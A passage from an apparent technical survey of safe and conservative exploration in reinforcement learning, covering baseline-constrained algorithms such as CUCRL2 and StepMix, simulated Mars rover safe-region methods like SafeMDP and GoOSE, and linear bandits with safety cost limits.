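To check this condition before trying a policy, the agent needs a conservative estimate of what the policy will earn. It can get one from a model with confidence intervals for the reward and next-state probabilities of each state and action. These intervals define a set of plausible MDPs that contains the true MDP with high probability.

The agent then evaluates the proposed policy in the worst of these MDPs. It gives every state a value of zero and repeatedly adds one more step. In each state, it uses the lowest plausible reward and the transition probabilities that lead to the worst plausible future. After enough repetitions, every state's value rises by nearly the same amount each time. That amount is the pessimistic gain g⁻, and the remaining difference between the best and worst states is a pessimistic span, sp. With high probability, n steps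 of the policy then earn, on average and from any starting state, at least

n(g⁻ − ε) − sp,

where ε is the tolerance at which the calculation stops.

The baseline needs no such evaluation because Garcelon and colleagues assume that its gain g₀ and span sp₀ are known from historical records. Over t steps it earns at most g₀t + sp₀ on average. If the agent has used a series of policies, the jth for nⱼ steps, it can check

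Σ [nⱼ(gⱼ⁻ − εⱼ) − spⱼ] ≥ (1 − α)(g₀t + sp₀).

Every change of policy counts as a loss of one span in this sum because the agent assumes it starts in the worst state. If the agent can't determine the baseline's gain and span from the records, it can use an optimistic estimate for the floor and a pessimistic one for its past earnings on the baseline. The researchers call this approach very pessimistic.

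### The CUCRL2 algorithm

CUCRL2 adds this check to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning in MDPs without a fixed end. It divides the run into episodes, which here are just periods during which it keeps one policy. At the start of each one, it does the following:

1. It updates its estimates and confidence intervals with all the data so far, including data from the baseline. Following the baseline still teaches the agent how the environment reacts.
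2. It looks for the policy with the highest gain in any plausible MDP. This is the optimistic policy that UCRL2 would run.
3. It computes the pessimistic gain and span of that policy.
4. It checks whether the total would stay above the floor if it ran the policy for the whole episode. If the check succeeds, it runs the optimistic policy, and otherwise the baseline.
5. It ends the episode once it has used some action in some state about as often as in all earlier episodes together, or once the episode is one step longer than the last.

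CUCRL2 adds the final step's limit on episode length to UCRL2. Unlike a bandit algorithm, which commits to a single round, CUCRL2 commits to a policy for an episode of unknown length. The limit lets it calculate how much a bad policy could lose. The check does not count a pessimistic gain above the floor in the new policy's favor, since the episode might end almost immediately.

The deductions for the starting state slow the agent down even while it follows the baseline. In the inventory experiment, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With α = 0.1, each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the calculated budget, so a baseline episode must last at least 12 steps to produce a net increase. The first episode has one step and each later episode is at most one step longer than the last, so the calculated budget becomes positive after 276 steps at the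 earliest. A bandit algorithm with the same default reward would have a positive budget after one round.

### How long the agent stays on the baseline

The regret of CUCRL2 is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

R(UCRL2) + (g⋆ − g₀)N₀ + sp₀√(SAT log(T/δ)).

The first term is the ordinary regret of UCRL2 during the episodes in which the optimistic policy ran. The second is the loss from running the baseline for N₀ steps, which is N₀ times the difference between the optimal gain g⋆ and the baseline's gain. The third accounts for random variation in the baseline's rewards and for starting it in unfavourable states.

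To bound N₀, Garcelon and colleagues apply Wu and colleagues' argument about the last default round to the last baseline episode. In an MDP, the apparent losses from exploring also include one span per episode. There can be about √(2SAT ln T) episodes, so these deductions alone can reach order √T. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, N₀ is at most

(D + Υ)√(SAT)/(αg₀) + S²A(D + Υ)²/(αg₀)²,

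where D and Υ measure how long it takes to get from one state to another. The whole regret is still of order √T, as for UCRL2 without the constraint.

In episodic tasks, the environment resets after every H steps, as if the shop started each year with the same stock. Returning to the baseline at the start of an episode therefore earns the baseline's full value, and the bandit argument applies again with episodes in place of rounds. The number of baseline episodes that the paper's episodic algorithm needs grows only logarithmically.

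| Setting | Return to the baseline | Bound on time spent on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Earns its usual reward at once | Constant, apart from logarithms |
| Episodic MDP | Earns its usual value from the next reset | Logarithmic in T |
| MDP without resets | May start from a poor state | Up to order √T |

The bandit and episodic bounds differ little, because the bandit constant also contains a logarithm. The bound is much larger without resets. But these are all upper bounds, and the √T could come from the method of proof. The paper gives no lower bound showing that an agent without resets must follow the baseline for that long.

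### The worst-case diameter

The diameter D is a standard measure of how hard it is to move around an MDP. It is the longest average travel time from one state to another when each trip uses the fastest policy for that pair. The worst-case diameter Υ uses the slowest policy instead. If one ordering rule restocks an empty shelf immediately and another does so with a probability of 1% each month, getting from an empty shelf to a stocked one takes one month under the first rule and 100 months on average under the second. Since the bound on N₀ contains (D + Υ)², a slow policy like the second can increase it by a factor of thousands, even if no sensible manager would use that policy.

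UCRL2 needs only D because its estimates are optimistic. They assume that an agent in a bad state will take the best route out, so the values of two states can't differ by more than the reward lost along that route. A pessimistic estimate has to evaluate the proposed policy as it is. If that policy leaves bad states slowly, their values are far below those of good states, and the deduction for an unknown starting state is correspondingly large.

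Υ is finite only if every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. Garcelon and colleagues assume this property, called ergodicity, which rules out traps. UCRL2 on its own requires only that, for each pair of states, some policy leads from either one to the other. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without resets requires ergodicity and the dependence on Υ.

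The assumption is so strong that the paper's own inventory problem doesn't satisfy it. The baseline never orders beyond four units, so it never takes the shop from an empty shelf to a stock of five. If the shop never orders, its stock can't rise. Υ is therefore infinite, and the theorems don't cover the experiment.

### The inventory experiment

The shop in the experiment has a capacity of six and uniformly random demand, and the baseline rule is to refill to four. The optimal gain is 0.603 and the baseline's is 0.565, about 6% lower. Each run lasted 70,000 steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs for several values of α. An agent that never left the baseline would have a regret of about 2,660 over a run.

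CUCRL2's regret at first grew at the same rate as the baseline's, because the check kept it on the baseline policy. It then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It made this transition sooner when α was larger. UCRL2 learned faster throughout, since nothing prevented it from trying very poor policies early on.

The researchers counted violations over the first 15,000 steps, about a fifth of the run. CUCRL2 satisfied the condition at every value of α, while UCRL2 violated it "a significant number of times", most often when α was small.

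They report exact rates for two other problems. In the first, the agent must walk around a pit in a 3 × 4 grid to reach a goal within ten steps. With α = 0.05, the unconstrained learner was below the floor in 83% of the first 300 episodes. In the second, the agent maintains a machine with several components, and the baseline is a nearly optimal replacement rule with 30% random actions mixed in. With α = 0.001, UCRL2 violated the condition 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns, while CUCRL2 had no violations.

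The inventory test used a modified algorithm that re-evaluated all its past policies with the latest data at every episode, as Conservative UCB does with past pulls. This makes the check less pessimistic, but the researchers note that it invalidates their regret proof. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model-based check can prevent violations in a small shop, but it provides little evidence about the theorem, which concerns a more cautious algorithm and a class of environments that excludes the shop.

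### A lower bound for episodic tasks

Later researchers made more progress on tasks with resets. Yang and colleagues used their budget argument for bandits, described in the last section, to prove the first lower bound for conservative learning in episodic MDPs. Their reduction converts any lower bound for unconstrained learners into one for conservative learners, so they didn't have to construct a new set of difficult environments.

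Take the episodes in which a conservative agent does not run the baseline. On their own, they form the run of an unconstrained learner. Suppose every unconstrained learner has a regret of at least ξ√m after m episodes in some environment, for a constant ξ. Write V₀ for the baseline's expected reward per episode and Δ₀ for its gap to the optimum. The shortfall below the floor after m exploratory episodes is then at least

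ξ√m − (αV₀ + Δ₀)m.

As in the bandit case, this peaks at ξ²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)). Only baseline episodes can cover the shortfall, and each contributes αV₀. The agent therefore needs at least ξ²/(4αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) baseline episodes, and each adds Δ₀ to the regret.

In an episodic MDP, ξ² is of order H³SA, so the minimum regret over K episodes is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

The second term is the extra regret attributed to the safety constraint. In the bound for the 2020 episodic algorithm, this term contains H⁵S²A, which is larger by a factor of SH², or 1,200 for the grid with 12 states and ten steps. Yang and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that uses the same kind of pessimistic check but counts the baseline episodes more tightly. Most of the apparent extra regret in the earlier bound therefore came from the algorithm or its analysis rather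 than the constraint.

The formal setting assumes that running the baseline gives a known reward and ends the episode at once, so the agent learns nothing from it. A manager who follows the trusted ordering rule, however, still observes demand. The lower bound holds for the worst case, in which the baseline is uninformative, but an agent with an informative baseline might do better.

### When every episode must meet the floor

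Under the constraints described so far, good episodes could offset bad ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the expected reward of every episode to reach a threshold γ. The agent can't carry surplus reward from one episode to the next. In each episode, its expected reward can fall below the baseline's by at most κ = V₀ − γ, the margin by which the baseline exceeds the threshold.

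The StepMix algorithm uses this margin by departing from the baseline for only part of an episode. It first computes an optimistic policy. It then forms H + 1 candidate policies, each of which follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, with h from 0 to H. It estimates each candidate's value pessimistically and finds the smallest h for which the estimate reaches γ.

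The agent can usually go slightly further. Suppose the threshold γ is 2, and the pessimistic value is 2.3 with two baseline steps but 1.8 with only one. These two candidates differ only at the second step, where StepMix follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.6 and the baseline with probability 0.4. The pessimistic value is then 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 2. If no candidate meets the threshold, because even the estimate for the baseline is still too uncertain, the agent runs the baseline.

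With high probability, StepMix meets the threshold in every episode, and its regret is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ),

up to logarithms. The part that grows with K is the same as for the best unconstrained algorithms. Li and colleagues describe the additional term as matching the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a constant. This holds only while the baseline's gap Δ₀ is not much larger than κ. The lower bound contains 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) where StepMix has 1/κ², so with Δ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 0.05 the two differ by a factor of 11, before counting the S/κ term. They also belong to different conditions, since the lower bound allows agents to save. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the stricter condition.

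A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses at random at the start of each episode whether to run the optimistic policy or the baseline throughout. The condition then holds on average over that choice, but the chosen policy may be below the threshold. Li and colleagues motivate the stricter condition with a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk. Neither algorithm guarantees this, because an episode with an acceptable expected reward can still end in a fall.

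If no baseline policy is available, the agent can learn one from records of an unknown safe policy. For StepMix, Li and colleagues prove similar guarantees when the number of recorded episodes is of order H⁵SA/κ̄², where κ̄ is half the margin by which the unknown policy exceeds γ. Halving that margin quadruples the number of episodes needed.

Both algorithms were tested on random MDPs with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, over ten trials. Both converged to the optimal policy without violating the threshold, while an unconstrained algorithm violated it in early episodes. A smaller test included two algorithms designed for general cost limits. One left the baseline earlier than StepMix but had much higher regret, and the other never left it. The tests confirm that StepMix works as intended, but the environments are too small to show how it would perform in a realistic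 task.

### Checking a policy without a model

All these algorithms keep separate estimates for every state and action, which is impossible if the state is a camera image or a set of continuous measurements. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, replace the model with importance sampling, which uses the records of old policies to estimate the value of a new one. If the new policy would have produced a recorded episode twice as often as the mixture of old policies did, that episode counts double. The agent can compute this ratio without knowing how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

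The COPTIMIST algorithm caps very large weights and adds a margin of error to each estimate. It selects the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, then sums the pessimistic estimates of all policies used so far, including the new one. If the total is below the floor, it runs the baseline for that episode. The regret from these baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with K, as in the earlier episodic result.

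The guarantee depends on how much the policies overlap. Daoudi and colleagues assume that any policy under consideration produces episodes sufficiently similar to those from any mixture of policies the agent may have run before. The shop's baseline would violate this assumption because it never orders beyond four units, so its records contain no information about a rule that fills the shelf to six. Designers can meet the assumption by allowing only policies with enough randomness, but then the trusted policy must sometimes take actions its owners might not have chosen.

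Long episodes make the overlap worse because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' probabilities at every step. If the new policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.6 and a single old policy gave it 0.5, the weight is about 6 for an episode of 10 steps and about 9,100 for one of 50 steps. The agent must either use estimates that depend on a handful of episodes or cap the weights and accept a bias. In both cases the margin of error grows, and a pessimistic check keeps the agent on the baseline for longer.

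## A simulated Mars rover: enlarging the safe region from its edge

Garcelon and colleagues' regret bound for CUCRL2 holds only in environments without traps. A Mars rover can drive into a crater too steep to climb out of, and nobody can pull it out. In most of the studies in this section, the known safe region is a set of states, such as the ground around the landing site, and the rover enters new ground only after it has evidence that it is safe. If the assumptions hold, violations are very unlikely, and the cost of exploring is time, measurements and uncollected reward.

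### Why standard exploration needs a way back

Many exploration algorithms favour unfamiliar states. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that the guarantees for such algorithms assume ergodicity, here meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Under this assumption an agent can eventually recover from any mistake, but a helicopter can't recover from a crash. They also note that skiers avoid valleys without a lift, since they couldn't get back out.

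They therefore define safety by the ability to return. Suppose the operators recall the rover at a random time. An outbound policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy that then brings the rover home with probability at least p, averaged over all the terrains still possible given the data.

Simpler definitions of safety are inadequate. When actions have random effects, a list of safe states is not enough, because the risk depends on how often the rover visits them. If each crossing of an icy ridge carries a 10% risk of a fatal slide, the rover survives one crossing with probability 90% but ten crossings with probability 35%. Requiring every possible terrain to contain some way back is not enough either. If the way home is on the left in half of the terrains and on the right in the other half, the rover has no basis for choosing which way to turn.

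Averaging the possible terrains into a single model is misleading too. Suppose a passage is either always open or always blocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to pass succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying always gets home eventually. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given level is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm still uses the averaged model, but subtracts a penalty for every action with an uncertain effect. They prove that the estimate never exceeds the true probability of return, provided the rover's initial beliefs about the terrain are correct. The algorithm first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that meets the level. Because the estimate can be too low, the algorithm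 rejects some acceptable moves. In one test, a move had an 80% chance of a safe return, but the algorithm made it only when the required level was 60% or lower.

### More exploration with a return rule

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° and up slopes of up to 5°, and it measured distant heights less accurately than near ones. The researchers used the drop in the height map's entropy to measure how much uncertainty the rover removed.

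| Required level of safety | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover with the strictest rule learned more than twice as much. A rover that applied the 0.98 level to the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

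Among the constrained rovers, the one at level 0.98 learned about a fifth as much as the less cautious one at 0.70. However, these figures come from a single area, and a rover that takes more risk can do well by luck in one simulation. The algorithm also replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home, so the level applies to each plan, and the risk over all 15,000 steps can be higher.

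### Learning about ground before driving on it

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) prove how much of the area a rover will eventually explore using an algorithm called SafeMDP. Moldovan and Abbeel don't prove this for their rover. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the rover knows where every move leads and that moves have no random effects. The rover doesn't know the safety feature, a number for each state that must not fall below a threshold h. Repeated visits to a state add no risk in this setting, so a set of safe states is now enough to define safety.

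SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015 for bandits. Engineers have used SafeOpt to tune a flying robot's controller without trying dangerous settings. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for each setting and certifies settings that are similar enough to proven ones. It then tries a setting that could be the best so far or one that could enlarge the certified set. StageOpt, from 2018, finishes enlarging the set before it looks for the best setting. Both algorithms can jump between any two certified settings, but a rover has to drive from one place to another and back.

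SafeMDP predicts the safety feature with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and a standard deviation for every location. The model assumes that nearby locations have similar values, and a function called the kernel specifies how quickly this similarity fades with distance. Suppose the standard deviation of every height is 10 m before any measurements, and ρ(d) is the correlation between heights d metres apart. One nearly exact measurement then reduces the standard deviation at distance d to

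10 √(1 − ρ(d)²) metres.

With the kernel that Turchetta and colleagues chose for Mars, this is 0.9 m at a distance of 1 m, 4.1 m at 5 m and 8.5 m at 14.5 m. One measurement therefore gives useful information only about its immediate surroundings. It isn't enough to approve even a 1 m step, because the safety rule in their test allows a rise of only 0.47 m.

The proof also requires a smoothness constant L, known as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the safety feature can change per unit of distance. If the pessimistic estimate for one cell is l, the feature at distance d must be at least l − Ld. In each round, SafeMDP does the following:

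1. It computes a confidence interval for every cell and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that cell, so a certified cell stays certified.
2. It certifies every cell for which l − Ld ≥ h holds, measured from some cell in the current safe region.
3. It adds a certified cell to the region only if the rover can reach it in one move and return through certified cells.
4. It looks for "expanders", cells in the region that would certify new ground if their optimistic estimates were correct.
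5. It drives along the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval and takes a measurement there.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left or all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

### Five cells in a row

Suppose the rover stands in the first of five cells with slopes of 14°, 16°, 21°, 26° and 20°. Only its own cell is known to be safe. Slopes above 25° are unsafe, measurements are accurate to within 1°, and the slopes of adjacent cells differ by at most L = 6°. Since steep slopes are dangerous, the higher estimate of a cell's slope is now the pessimistic one.

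The rover measures cell 1 and finds a slope of at most 15°. Cell 2 can then have a slope of at most 21°, which is safe, but cell 3 could have a slope of 27°. The rover moves to cell 2 and measures a slope of at most 17° there. This limits cell 3 to 23°, so the rover can certify it as safe. In cell 3 it measures a slope of at most 22°, so cell 4 could have a slope of 28°. Even if cell 3 had the most favourable value, 20°, cell 4 could still have a slope of 26°. Further measurements therefore could not certify cell 4, and the rover stops with three certified cells.

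The rover would also have stopped there if cell 4 had a safe slope of 24°, because even an exact reading of 21° in cell 3 is consistent with a slope of 27° in cell 4. The return rule can also exclude ground. If cell 3 lay below a ledge that the rover could descend but not climb, the rover would stay out of that cell until it had certified another way back.

### How many measurements are enough

Let R(ε) be the set of cells that a rover could add to its initial region by repeating these steps if it knew the safety feature of every cell in its region to within ε. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe cell. With the same probability, after at most t* measurements its region includes all of R(ε) and nothing outside R(0). Here t* is the smallest number that satisfies

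t*/(βγ) ≥ C|R(0)|/ε²,

where |R(0)| is the number of cells in R(0) and C depends on the measurement noise. The quantity γ is the most information that t* measurements can provide about the safety feature, and β sets the width of the confidence intervals. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side. Rough terrain increases γ, and hence the number of measurements, because each one is informative about fewer neighbours.

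The theorem shows that the number of measurements is finite but is of little use for planning a mission. With 1,000 reachable cells, δ = 0.05, the noise and accuracy of the Mars test, and γ set to just 1, t* exceeds 500 billion. The test used at most 525 measurements. The bound also excludes driving, although the rover may have to cross its whole region between two measurements.

The simulated test area measured 120 by 70 m and was divided into 1 m cells. The rover could climb 30° slopes, but the researchers set the safety threshold at 25°. With SafeMDP, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and took no unsafe actions. A version that measured the most uncertain safe cell, whether or not this could enlarge the known safe region, was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. Without the requirement that it be able to return to the known safe region, the rover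 quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the slope limit, it drove over the rim of a crater.

To get this result with so few measurements, the researchers departed from their theorem. They certified cells directly from the confidence intervals, without L, and fixed β at 2, although the theorem requires at least several hundred. By their formula, this gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, so a borderline cell would be unsafe about 8% of the time even if the model were right. They also had to tune the kernel to achieve both safety and good coverage. The test is evidence that slope and return rules are both necessary on such terrain, but avoiding accidents on one map with a tuned model doesn't confirm the theorem.

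### Checking only what the goal requires

SafeMDP certifies everything it can, even if the rover only needs to reach one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces an algorithm, GoOSE, that avoids much of this work. An ordinary exploration algorithm, which need not account for safety, proposes a goal, and GoOSE determines whether the agent may go there.

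GoOSE maintains a pessimistic region of certified cells and a larger, optimistic region that also includes cells that might still prove safe. The proposed goal must lie in the optimistic region. If GoOSE has already certified the goal, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified cells, for example by the length of the path to the goal through each of them. It then finds the highest-ranked cell that a measurement in some certified cell could help certify, and takes that measurement. It repeats this process until it has certified the goal or ruled it out. If it rules the goal out, it requests another.

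In the five-cell example, a rover with a goal in cell 2 could go there after one measurement, without examining cell 3. GoOSE can also certify a whole chain of cells in one pass when the data allow it, while SafeMDP extends its region by only one step per measurement. The worst-case bound on measurements has the same form for both algorithms, because a goal may require exploring the entire region.

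Turchetta and colleagues compared the algorithms on 64 pairs of starting points and goals from 16 locations on Mars. They also tested SEO, a method that Wachi, Sui and two others published in 2018. The figures are averages relative to SafeMDP.

| | SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 100% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 100% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
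| Computing time per iteration | 100% | 37.8% | 518% |

On 800 artificial maps, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. The better method for a rover depends on whether measurements or driving are more limited. GoOSE took the fewest measurements, but the cost of its route was about 18 times that of SEO's. SEO, however, may fail to find a safe path that exists. The researchers suggest that GoOSE could reduce driving by including the rover's position in its ranking of cells.

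### Stopping the expansion early

A rover often has no fixed destination and should instead collect as much reward as possible, such as scientific data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) applies the two stages of StageOpt to this problem. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region as SafeMDP does, then treats the region as fixed and learns which route inside it yields the most reward. In its basic form, the first stage continues until the rover has accurately measured the safety of all expanders, even if the ground beyond them offers no reward.

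An early stopping rule called ES² reduces this waste. It assumes that every uncertified cell that might be safe is safe, and it gives those cells their optimistic rewards and certified cells their pessimistic rewards. If the best plan under these assumptions never leaves the certified region, further expansion isn't worthwhile. For example, the rover can stop expanding the region if it can earn at least 0.7 per step inside and at most 0.6 outside. A variant, P-ES², also accounts for the probability that each outside cell is safe. It stops sooner but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

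Wachi and Sui tested the methods on Mars data in a 40 by 30 grid, with a randomly generated reward. They compared the reward the methods collected with the reward collected by a rover that knew all slopes and rewards from the start.

| Method | Share of the informed rover's reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SEO | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |

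No method took an unsafe action. SafeMDP scored lowest because it ignores reward. Fully expanding the safe region before optimisation lost about half of the possible reward, and ES² recovered more than half of that loss. At least on this map, most of the lost reward therefore came from certifying areas that the rover did not need to visit.

SNO-MDP's policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal in all but t* steps. Because t* counts driving steps as well as measurements, its formula has an extra factor for the time needed to cross the terrain. ES² replaces t* with the actual stopping time, which can be much shorter. The guarantee then allows a larger gap to the optimum, because the rover has had less time to measure rewards.

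### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

SafeMDP, GoOSE and SNO-MDP all require each action to have a single, known outcome. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) drop this requirement in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. They compare their approach to a tightrope walker practising a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. Their agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous but has to discover which ones lead to danger later.

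Designers supply analogies between actions instead of a smooth safety feature. An analogy matches the possible outcomes of one action with those of another and limits how much their probabilities can differ in total. After many jumps on safe ground, the agent can use the results to predict the outcome of a similar jump over a pit.

To approve an action, the agent must know every state the action could lead to. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has at least a known probability τ. If τ is 5%, a possible outcome has less than a 1% chance of staying unseen in 90 trials. They also assume that the safe region always contains a close enough analogue for each step of the way back from new ground, with a total difference of at most τ/4. Without this assumption, the agent could stop expanding the safe region and never reach the optimum.

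Their algorithm, ASE, is "PAC-MDP" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which means that, with high probability, it falls short of the best safe policy by more than ε on at most a polynomial number of steps. Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on ε, this bound is of order HmSA, where H reflects the time needed to travel through the safe region and m is the number of trials required for each action. Travel time matters because a safe agent may have to cross its whole region to find an informative action that it is allowed to take, whereas an unconstrained agent can learn something from an unfamiliar action one step away. When travel time is the main difficulty, m grows like H⁴ and the bound like H⁵, so doubling the travel time multiplies the bound by 32. Roderick and colleagues say that the bound isn't tight and doesn't capture the benefit of directing exploration towards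 the goal.

The researchers measured that benefit in two small games, running each algorithm five times. In one game, the agent jumps between islands surrounded by dangerous states. ASE reached no unsafe state in either game and took far fewer poor actions than the other safe algorithms. In the island game, three algorithms without safety constraints reached an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states. The safest of these three, which also directs its exploration towards reward, had relatively few accidents even without a safety rule. The safe algorithms benefited from analogies that the researchers chose to suit the games, and it is unclear who could supply equally reliable ones for an unfamiliar planet.

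### A wrong smoothness constant

In the five-cell example, the largest difference in slope between neighbouring cells is 6°, and the rover was given exactly this value for L. Other values of L lead to different results with the same slopes and measurements.

| L used by the rover | Cells certified at the start or from safe ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 1 to 4 | Enters cell 4, which is unsafe |
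| 6° | 1 to 3 | Stops at the edge of the unsafe cell |
| 10° | 1 and 2 | Never enters cell 3, which is safe |
| 12° | 1 | Never leaves the starting cell |

If L is too small, the rover can have an accident that it had estimated to be impossible. Setting L too large permanently keeps the rover off some safe ground, because extra measurements can't compensate for the overestimate. No value of L is useful at a cliff, where the slope changes abruptly.

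Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to estimate, and in their GoOSE tests they again relied on the confidence intervals. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) does the same in continuous spaces and notes that, with a suitable kernel, this approximates expansion based on distance. But the kernel then contains the smoothness assumption. In the Mars example, one measurement left a standard deviation of 0.9 m at a point 1 m away. Doubling the kernel's length scale reduces this to about 0.45 m, even though the ground is no smoother.

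*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces L with a limit derived from the kernel and the function's norm, which measures how rough the function is relative to that kernel. This makes the theory more coherent, since the confidence intervals already depend on the same norm. The method still requires information about roughness, though, and a norm is harder to picture than a maximum change in slope per metre.

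The width of the intervals is another weak point. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms known to its authors replaced the proven widths with a constant, usually β = 2. If the intervals are too narrow, the algorithm can classify unsafe points as safe. The paper describes an alternative, LoSBO, that determines the safe set only from a smoothness constant and a fixed error margin, so a badly fitted Gaussian process can't make the set too large. A wrong smoothness constant still can.

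Smoothness assumptions can also greatly increase the data required. Vignola and colleagues assume that the environment's noise is normally distributed. They could allow a broader class of noise by assuming Lipschitz continuous dynamics, costs, rewards and policies, but the number of samples required would then grow exponentially with episode length. If small errors grew by a factor of 1.5 per step, for instance, they would be more than 3,000 times as large after 20 steps.

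### Safe ground beyond an unsafe gap

Cell 5 has a slope of only 20°, but the rover would have to cross cell 4 to get there. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in cell 5 and at most 0.6 in the first three cells. By staying in those three cells, the rover loses 0.4 per step for as long as it operates, just as the clinic that prescribes only proven drugs keeps losing reward.

The loss doesn't appear in any of the guarantees. SafeMDP's "complete" exploration covers only cells that the rover can certify step by step from its starting region. SNO-MDP's optimum is the best policy within that same area, so a rover that stays in cell 3 forever counts as optimal. ASE is likewise compared only with policies that remain on ground from which the agent can safely return. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves for its algorithm that the safe region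 keeps expanding and the model keeps improving until they reach an equilibrium, but this doesn't imply that the agent has reached all the safe ground.

Different prior knowledge could open up cell 5, such as a second safe region on the far side, or an action that takes the rover across without touching cell 4, as the jumps do in the island game. Otherwise the rover has to accept some risk to get there. If crossing cell 4 wrecks the rover with probability q, and a wrecked rover earns nothing, the crossing increases expected reward over a long mission whenever 1 − q exceeds 0.6, so an agent that maximised only expected reward would accept almost a 40% chance of destroying itself.

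## Linear bandits with a safety limit: how slack sets the price

The rover had to either enter a cell or stay out of it. A doctor testing a new drug has more freedom, because they can give it to a small share of patients or substitute it for a small part of the standard dose. If the standard treatment is well below the safety limit, the doctor can learn about the new drug without exceeding the limit.

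Researchers study this situation as a linear bandit. As with the website designs that share features, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d numbers, here the doses of d drugs, with weights the agent doesn't know. The expected safety cost is another such sum, and after each action the agent observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. The known safe region is a single action whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit τ by the slack, Γ = τ − c₀. Δ₀ is the reward gap between the safe action and the best action that respects the limit.

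### How much of an untested action the limit allows

Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5 and the standard treatment costs 0.4. The agent knows nothing about a new treatment, so it has to assume the worst possible cost, 1. If it gives the new treatment with probability p and the standard one otherwise, the expected cost stays within the limit as long as

(1 − p)c₀ + pc ≤ τ, or p ≤ (τ − c₀)/(c − c₀),

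where c is the assumed cost of the new treatment. Here the permitted share is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The agent tries the new treatment in one round out of six on average, so information about it arrives at a sixth of the usual rate.

The share grows as the agent learns. Once the data show that the new treatment costs at most 0.7, the agent may use it a third of the time. Once they show that it costs at most 0.5, the agent may use it every time. If the true cost is 0.7, even a fully informed agent would have to keep mixing the two treatments, so regret is measured against the best permitted mixture. According to *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), a best mixture with m safety limits never needs more than m + 1 actions.

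The starting share shrinks as slack decreases. If the standard treatment has a cost of 0.49, the share is 1 in 51. If its cost is exactly 0.5, the share is zero, and the agent can never try the new treatment unless it learns about the new treatment's cost in some other way.

### Average cost or the cost of every action

A random choice keeps the expected cost within the limit, but one patient in six still receives the full untested treatment. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025, revised 2026) states that its guarantee covers the probabilities chosen before the draw but not the action drawn.

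A stricter rule limits the expected cost of every action played. The agent can then move only part of the way from the safe action a₀ towards a new action b, and plays

(1 − ρ)a₀ + ρb.

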